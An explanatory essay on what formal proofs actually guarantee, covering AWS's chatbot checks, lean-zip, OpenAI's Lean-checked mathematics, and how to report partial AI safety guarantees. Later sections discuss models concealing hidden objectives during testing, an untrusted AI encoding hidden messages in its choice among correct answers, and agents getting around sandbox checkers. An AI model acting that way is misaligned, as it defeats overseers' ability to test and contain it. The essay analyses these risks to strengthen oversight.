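A full-time employee who started 14 months ago asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that the employee can take it. In logic, this becomes full-time = true, months = 14 and eligible = true. The solver looks for a case in which the rule and the employee's facts hold but the answer is false, much as CBMC looks for an execution that violates a property. No such case exists, so the answer follows from the rule. If the employee had started nine months ago, the answer would contradict the rule. If the employee had not mentioned working full-time, the rule would not determine whether the answer was true.

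Only the solver's step is a proof, and it can't detect mistakes in the other steps.

| Step | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Writing the document | The company now grants leave after six months, but nobody updated the handbook |
| Turning the document into rules | "After twelve months" becomes months > 12, which excludes someone with exactly twelve |
| Translating the conversation | "I started last spring" becomes 12 months, but the employee has served 10 |
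| Stating the facts | The employee is mistaken about being full-time |

Contradictory rules are worse. If another page of the handbook requires only six months, the two rules cannot both hold for a full-time employee with eight months. The software can then prove any answer, as with the impossible assumption 3^x = 5, unless it checks for contradictions first.

AWS expects customers to find mistakes in their rules. Customers test a policy with sample questions and answers, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced a feature that writes these samples. *Build reliable AI systems with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS guide reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, teaches developers to correct the rules after testing. *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows* (2025), another guide reposted by the Hub, warns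 that the method can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit decisions that need human judgement.

The advertisements make broader claims. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a chatbot's response is accurate. It also said that the tools verify compliance with policies created by experts, which is much closer to what the solver establishes. An answer that complies with an outdated policy can still be inaccurate.

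### What does "up to 99%" measure?

AWS put the checks on general sale in August 2025. Its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and, in the same sentence, "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up. The AWS news blog shortened the accuracy claim to "up to 99% verification accuracy", which sounds like a property of the proof. AWS was still using the figure in June 2026, when *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) recommended the checks to finance, healthcare and legal firms.

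A proof can't be 99% valid, so the figure has to describe the whole process, including the translations. Anything short of 100% would come mostly from mistranslated text or answers the solver could not settle. In this respect, reporting the figure is more candid than claiming "a verifiable proof".

But "accuracy at detecting correct responses" could mean several things. The table applies three of these meanings to 1,000 answers, 900 correct and 100 wrong.

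| Possible meaning | A result that would fit |
|---|---|
| The check approves 99% of correct answers | It approves 891 correct answers and 40 wrong ones |
| 99% of the answers it approves are correct | It approves 99 correct answers and 1 wrong one, and leaves 900 for a person to review |
| 99% of its verdicts are right | It approves all 900 correct answers and 10 wrong ones |

AWS's wording is probably closest to the first meaning, which puts no limit on how many wrong answers get through, the number a bank would care about most. "Up to" also makes 99% the best result rather than the typical one, so a company with a long, vague handbook may do much worse.

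Customers already have to write or generate test questions, so they can use them to measure the error rate on their own policy. A company could then report: "The solver proved that this answer, as translated, follows from version 7 of our leave rules. In a test of 1,000 answers about those rules, the check approved 2 of the 100 wrong ones."

### lean-zip and "Not tested. Proved."

The slogan comes from *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), the slides for a March talk by Lean's chief architect. De Moura said that a general-purpose AI had converted the C compression library zlib to Lean, passed the test suite and proved the code correct: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The AI had help from Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that Morrison built the program, lean-zip, with Anthropic's Claude Code in about 660 sessions between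 February and April.

A later slide gives the theorem. For any data d of fewer than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte) and any compression level k,

decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

This result is strong but narrower than "correct" and "every possible input" imply. The size limit is the least important restriction, because a second theorem, about the DEFLATE format that zlib uses inside its files, replaces it with a maximum output size that the caller sets.

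The theorem's omissions about compression itself are more important. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. So would a compressor and decompressor that misread the zlib format in the same way, although no other program could open their files. Lean-zip's passing the test suite is some evidence against both faults, so the claim depends partly on the testing dismissed in the slogan. The theorem covers only the decompression of data that lean-zip itself compressed, not damaged or malicious files. It also does not cover the original C library, which the AI translated but did not verify.

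*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a researcher's attack on lean-zip in April. The researcher told a Claude agent to look for flaws, after removing the theorems and documentation so that it would not learn the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing nearly 106 million executions. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but exposed two bugs that no theorem covered.

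One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes crashed the program.

The other was the memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number a 64-bit machine can hold, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them. Every version of Lean 4 released up to then had this bug.

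The post's title is about as misleading as the slogan, because Lean had proved nothing about the code that contained the bugs. Georg Weissenbacher (2026) made this objection on social media to someone who took the post to mean that formally verified code had real problems. The post also credits ten AI agents with building lean-zip, but de Moura's slides attribute the agents to another project, Radix.

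The fuzzing results provide little evidence for or against the theorem, because the fuzzers tested mainly for crashes and memory errors. lean-zip's good record on memory is probably due more to the Lean language than to a theorem about the data returned. A fuller claim would read, "For data under one gibibyte, decompressing what lean-zip compressed returns the original. We assume that Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly. We have not verified the code that opens ZIP archives."

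### Ten mathematical results

Mathematicians want to know whether a statement is true, not whether a program runs correctly on somebody's computer. Lean checks whether the statement is true. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August 2026, announced solutions to or substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. An unreleased model had produced the results, and each came with a Lean proof. The theorems in the Lean files are correct, but a reader still has to check what they state and what they assume.

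The assumptions are easy to check because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The check is needed because anyone can "prove" any statement in one line by declaring it as an axiom. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, teaches students to use the command to tell a complete proof from one that depends on something unproved. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a 2026 post by the software company noze, reports that OpenAI's files declare only the three axioms that Lean's mathematical library normally uses.

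Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, much as Cryspen's programmers could "admit" a module. Quartz (2026) reported that the repository contained no "sorry". noze found some, but only in a separate folder, where they are deliberate. Each file there states a theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof, so that a tool called Comparator can check OpenAI's proof against that statement. Lean's website uses Comparator to judge entries on a public leaderboard.

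Nobody can automate the last check, that the formal statement is the conjecture named in the paper. OpenAI made this check easier by listing the twelve main statements and where to find them, so a specialist can read those instead of a 249-page manuscript. On the day of release, the list gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that the reviewers were AI agents rather than mathematicians. In May, by contrast, nine mathematicians had written a 19-page companion paper to the model's solution of a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős.

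A Lean file doesn't settle other disputes about a paper. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI had not met academic standards, which a correct proof doesn't resolve. Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve. That number affects what readers can conclude about the model's ability from the ten results, but not whether the results are true. Lean also doesn't measure a result's importance. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

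### How a formal statement can go wrong

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example of a bad translation. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless author might write in Lean:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

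The statement that no natural numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. A completed proof therefore rules out mistakes that make a statement false.

Lean's acceptance of a proof doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the statement too easy. Suppose a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by 4. Fermat's own argument for n = 4 is enough to prove that version, so Lean would accept the proof, but the result would fall far short of the full theorem.

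The same reasoning applies to a much harder case in Xena's post, the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised using AI. The classification says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Xena regards the proof itself as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof could still succeed if a definition let too many groups onto the list, so somebody has to read the definitions.

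A formal statement of a problem can be long and hard to check. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines because Lean's main library lacks some of the concepts it needs. Cryptographers can test a specification by running it on official test data, but a conjecture has no such data.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add others later. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reported OpenAI's caution that results without Lean code might contain errors.

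The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code.

This is weak evidence for Lean. The three papers failed because of a single error, and an error placed at random had a 55% chance of falling in a paper without Lean code. The better reason to trust a checked proof is that Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign.

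However, the code doesn't always cover the main result of the paper it accompanies. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for around 38 of them, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. A sign error in the rest of the argument could therefore go undetected. An accurate citation of this paper would say that Lean has checked Corollary 5.4 but not the proof of Lech's conjecture.

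Checking that the code runs can also be difficult. The Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to run Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and declined to make any claims about it until it ran on a machine lent by Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Readers also need to know which version of Lean was used, because Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bug, since patched, that made a false proof look checked. By mid-November nobody had systematically run Xena's tests on the October papers, though the Xena post's author had no reason to expect failures.

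### Which claim is closest to its theorem?

| Claim | What a machine proved | What the claim adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI solved or advanced ten open problems | The formal statements | That they match the problems in the paper |
| lean-zip is proved correct "for every possible input" | Data under one gibibyte survives compression and decompression | Larger inputs, other properties, and Lean's runtime |
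| AWS provides "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate | The translated answer follows from the translated rules | Both translations, the document, and the user's facts |

OpenAI's August claim has the closest match between what was proved and what was advertised, because it advertised a set of theorems. Each October paper needs its own assessment. lean-zip has the next closest match. Its theorem is short and precise, but users want a program that works, which also depends on code and properties the theorem doesn't cover.

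AWS's claim is the furthest away, mainly because the solver proves something different for every answer. De Moura told the Minnesota audience that reading a formal specification and confirming that it is what you meant "remains the human job". A mathematician can do this for twelve statements, and a programmer for one line about compression, but nobody will read all the translations for a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day. The company running the chatbot has to rely on a measured error rate instead, so it needs to know what the 99% refers to.

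## Reporting partial safety guarantees about AI systems

Amazon's solver compares a chatbot's answers with rules from a company handbook. Some AI safety researchers want to check the actions of far more powerful systems in a similar way, using a mathematical model of the outside world instead of a handbook. That is still a research aim, but regulators and customers already want assurances about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Developers can offer only partial results, so it matters how they describe them.

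### What researchers have promised

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives examples of how these guarantees vary in strength. A yes-or-no proof might establish that two subsystems never run at the same time. A bound might establish that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. A weaker result gives an estimate that would approach a valid bound if the computation ran long enough, but nobody can be sure how close the current estimate is.

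A 1% bound on risk, even if valid, applies only to the world model. If there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, the real risk could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a stronger claim in the title of their 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One of their examples was a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make dangerous sequences.

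In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research areas, but states that current models and methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Proponents of guaranteed safety worked on the document, with Tegmark helping to coordinate the writing and Dalrymple contributing. It also lists narrower targets for proof, such as code that AI systems write and the measures used to contain those systems.

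Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple was working at the time, has funded research on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. In early 2025 supporters of the approach conceded that it had no compelling demonstrations yet, and expected the agency's projects to test it.

### The dispute over the world model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for some 20% of the risk. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

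Dickson also argued that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple cell. Researchers would also need data on the body's initial state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

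Ammann replies that a world model doesn't have to be exact. As with models of the Wi-Fi handshake, it only has to allow everything that can really happen. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that no pair would let the virus into a cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

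Testing whether a DNA sequence can enter human cells answers the point about simulating whole bodies, but Dickson was discussing whether a sequence could cause harm, which is a different property. A sequence that encodes a toxin, or a virus that kills crops, could pass the test. The test also needs a reliable model of how proteins bind, and Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. If somebody built it, an accurate label would be "cannot enter human cells, according to this model" rather than "provably safe DNA".

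A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". Anyone can make a model sound by allowing more possibilities, but eventually it allows so many that it proves nothing. A forecast that tomorrow's temperature will be between −100°C and 100°C is certain to be right, but it is useless for deciding what to wear. Another comment raised the question of how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, given that Ammann proposes the approach for AI systems that may be able to manipulate people.

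Ammann proposes formal safety guarantees for only some of what AI systems might do. Electricity grids and supply chains are good candidates because scientists understand them well. Nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation, so the approach doesn't suit chatbots. This limit is sensible, but it excludes the AI products most people use.

Short-lived guarantees can also be useful. Suppose an advanced AI controller flies a drone, and a simple backup controller can always stop it within 10 metres. Before each step, the verifier checks whether the drone will still be more than 10 metres from any obstacle two steps later. If not, the backup takes over. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the whole flight is safe. The guarantee depends on the stopping distance, which might be longer in a strong wind.

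A correct answer from an untrusted AI system could still contain a hidden message. If 1,024 answers are equally correct, the system can encode 10 bits in its choice among them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson expected it to help with proofs but not soon with models and specifications, while Ammann expected AI assistants to help people write those too. By late 2026, AI systems were writing very large proofs, but producing faithful models was still a problem, as with the AI-written model of Etcd.

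Part of the argument is about wording. Dickson took the Guaranteed Safe AI programme to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answered that it doesn't rely on a zero failure rate, because a specification can allow for some probability of harm, and Ammann agrees that it doesn't promise "100% safety". But the programme's name is likely to make people think it does.

There is more agreement about verifying ordinary software. Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying the code that important systems run on. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this is "not actually a substitute" for work on AI safety. So in the near term, guarantees are likely to cover pieces of software around an AI model rather than the model's behaviour.

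### What regulators ask for

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53. They argue that such rules increasingly presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control. Companies mostly supply tests of how the model behaves, but a model that conceals an objective during testing can produce the same results as one with no hidden objective.

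Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would reveal it in 1% of tests, then passing 1,000 tests reduces the probability to about one in 200,000. But the probability stays at 10%, however many tests the model passes, if such a model would never reveal the objective in a test. The evaluator has to assume one or the other and can't tell from the tests which assumption is right.

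Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile, though not necessarily false, if outsiders can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. They consider tests adequate for narrower claims, such as that a system's bias is within limits or that it has a particular ability. Their survey is incomplete because they checked only four of the 21 frameworks against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

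One proposal is for companies to add evidence from inside the model, such as the output of a simple classifier trained to recognise deception in the model's internal activity. Its proponents admit that this could replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. If trials fail, they want governments to narrow the claims that companies must support, which seems better than accepting weak evidence for broad claims.

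Formal results are more useful in a control argument, where the developer shows that the surrounding software limits the damage a model can do whatever its objectives are, rather than showing that the model has no hidden objective. One such limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an AI agent can run programs. Engineers can specify which files a program may change, but nobody has a comparable specification for "has no hidden objective".

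### How confident, and for how long?

A decision-maker also needs to know how much confidence to place in a safety argument. Barrett and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 method to the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They argued that the system could not help attackers much. Their case had seven components, and 95% confidence overall required 99.3% confidence in each. On the same assumptions, a case with 50 components would require about 99.9% in each, though this figure could be lower if several independent arguments supported the same claim.

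They estimated such probabilities by having AI language models play the experts on a panel. Others can rerun this procedure more easily than they could reassemble a human panel, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong.

They also distinguish a probability within a claim from confidence in the claim. Their example is a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose past forecasts of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, a developer could claim with low confidence that a system poses no risk, or with high confidence that the risk is at most 1%. If a report contains only one percentage, readers can't tell whether it is a probability within the claim or the confidence in it.

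*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing confidence in words, with four levels of audit. The table gives the paper's example conclusions in shortened form, its rough cost estimates, and its January 2026 forecasts of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Example conclusion | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
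| 2 | Months | We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | The company has complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

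The forecasts for levels 3 and 4 assumed significant investment soon. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing. Even so, the level 1 conclusion is a good model for a partial claim. It states how long the auditors looked and what they looked for, and it reports that they found no evidence without claiming that the system is safe. Formal verification appears only at level 4, where auditors would use verified software to record where data came from. This would make the records more trustworthy but would prove nothing about the model's behaviour.

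Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. They want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire when those conditions change or after a fixed period. They don't specify how long that period should be, and they note that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit.

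A certificate holder can't always keep the certified configuration fixed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many products depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice.

### Can people check a specification by reading it?

A company can publish its formal specification so that customers can see exactly what it proved. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested in *STL* whether people can judge such specifications. They showed 62 participants a grid-based game of capture the flag, with one team's rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win.

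A simple example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the rules are:

- at some time in the first 20 steps, the robot is at the flag;
- at some time in the first 20 steps, the robot is at home.

A robot that starts at home satisfies the rule about home immediately, so it can walk to the flag and stay there, even though the rules appear to require it to bring the flag home.

Participants answered 45% of their questions correctly on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%. Participants were biased towards that answer, doing well when a specification was valid but usually getting it wrong when the specification allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly prone to overconfidence.

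Siu and colleagues presented specifications as formulas, in English or as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy among the three formats. They also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

The experiment concerned one notation and one game, and only 13 participants rated themselves familiar with formal methods. Students on a specification course did better in an earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite, interpreting 89% of symbols correctly, though only 63% of incomplete operations. Still, the experiment's results are a reason not to rely on customers to notice what is missing from a formula or its word-for-word translation. A plain description should probably also give an example of something unwelcome that the property allows, such as "the robot may stay at the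 flag".

### A reporting form

Suppose a company advertises an AI coding agent with the claim "our agent's sandbox is formally verified". A small program, the file checker, approves or refuses each of the agent's requests to write a file. A request to write to "/workspace/../passwords" seems to stay inside the agent's workspace folder but leads out of it, because ".." means "go up one folder". The company's engineers have proved, within limits, that the file checker never approves such a request.

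The form below has a field for each of the six parts of a formal claim, plus fields for exclusions, expiry and repetition. The company and its product are invented, but Kani is the real Rust checker described earlier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artefact and version | The function that approves file writes in file checker 2.3.1, Linux edition |
| Property in plain words | The checker never approves a write outside the workspace. It may wrongly refuse a write inside it. |
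| Property in formal terms | For every path p within the bound, approve(p) ⇒ resolve(p) ∈ W. Here resolve(p) is the location reached after following every "..", and W is the set of locations inside the workspace. |
| Bound | Paths of up to 128 bytes. The checker also accepts paths of 129 to 4,096 bytes, which the proof does not cover. |
| Assumptions, and who checks them | Every write goes through the checker (platform team, every build). The workspace contains no links to outside folders, and the agent can't create any (security team, every release). The compiler, Linux and the hardware work correctly (nobody at the company). |
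| Tool | Kani; all unwinding assertions passed. The repository records the version and settings. |
| Not covered | Reading files, network access, harmful code that the agent writes inside the workspace |
| Expiry | Any change to the checker, its settings or the Linux version; otherwise 30 June 2027 |
| How to re-run | One command in the public repository, which takes 20 minutes on a laptop. The command also tests a copy that ignores "..", and that test must fail. |

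Filling in the form can improve the product. Entering the bound shows that the checker accepts paths longer than 128 bytes, which the proof does not cover. The engineers could make it reject these paths, and the proof would then cover every write the checker can approve. They would have to decide whether that coverage is worth rejecting some legitimate files.

The entry "nobody at the company" may embarrass the company, but it is useful to a bank that has its own team to monitor Linux vulnerabilities. The deliberately broken copy helps catch a check that passes because it examines almost nothing, as happened with two of the FreeRTOS proofs.

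The expiry date applies to the claim that customers are running the version the theorem describes, since the theorem itself will always be true of version 2.3.1. If the company replaces the language model behind its agent, the proof still holds, because it covers every path within the bound regardless of which model the agent uses. But a more capable model may be better at getting around the checker, so the company should reconsider whether the sandbox is sufficient.

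The same fields work for other kinds of result. For an image classifier, the property could be its certified accuracy, and the bound could be the size of the changes to each image.

Executives need something shorter:

"We proved that version 2.3.1 of our file checker never approves a write outside the agent's workspace, for file paths of up to 128 bytes. The proof assumes that every write goes through the checker and that no links lead out of the workspace. It does not cover reading files, network access or flaws in Linux, so it does not show that the agent is safe to use with confidential data."

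Most of the second sentence is about what the company hasn't proved. An executive deciding whether to give the agent access to customer records needs this information more than the name of the tool. Barrett and colleagues favour pictures over text for executives where possible, so the company could add a diagram of the whole sandbox with only the file checker shaded.

### What the form costs

The form replaces a six-word claim with a page of detail, and a large product might need hundreds of forms. Software can fill in the version, the tool and its settings whenever the engineers rerun a proof. People still have to write the plain description, the assumptions and the exclusions, and these entries are the most likely to be wrong.

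Many customers will never open the form, and those who do may overlook an important limit, as readers of Certora's report on Jupiter Lend easily could. A longer document could increase misplaced confidence if customers take length as a sign of thoroughness. Siu and colleagues want researchers to test new ways of presenting specifications before claiming they help, and the same should apply to this form. In the meantime, the company should put the two-sentence version wherever it would otherwise write "formally verified", rather than rely on a link to the details.

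Writing down limits is also easier than getting someone else to check the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems safe. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample was small, and only one person classified the papers. The "how to re-run" field makes an independent check easier, but someone still has to do it.

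The hardest problem is that a company that completes the form honestly may lose customers to a competitor that just writes "formally verified". The seL4 Foundation can use its trademark against misleading uses of the kernel's name, but no one holds a trademark on the word "verified". Navaie treats adopting stricter reporting as a coordination problem in which the first to adopt it is at a disadvantage. Large buyers could change this by requiring the form from every bidder. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that governments could require audits before buying AI services for health or defence. They also warn that auditors may hesitate to publish bad news about companies they depend on for future work.

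A company can also fill in every field truthfully after choosing a property that was easy to prove and matters little. Buyers can guard against this by listing what the sandbox must prevent before they see the form, then comparing their list with the stated property and exclusions. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors write down their questions and success criteria before they know the results.
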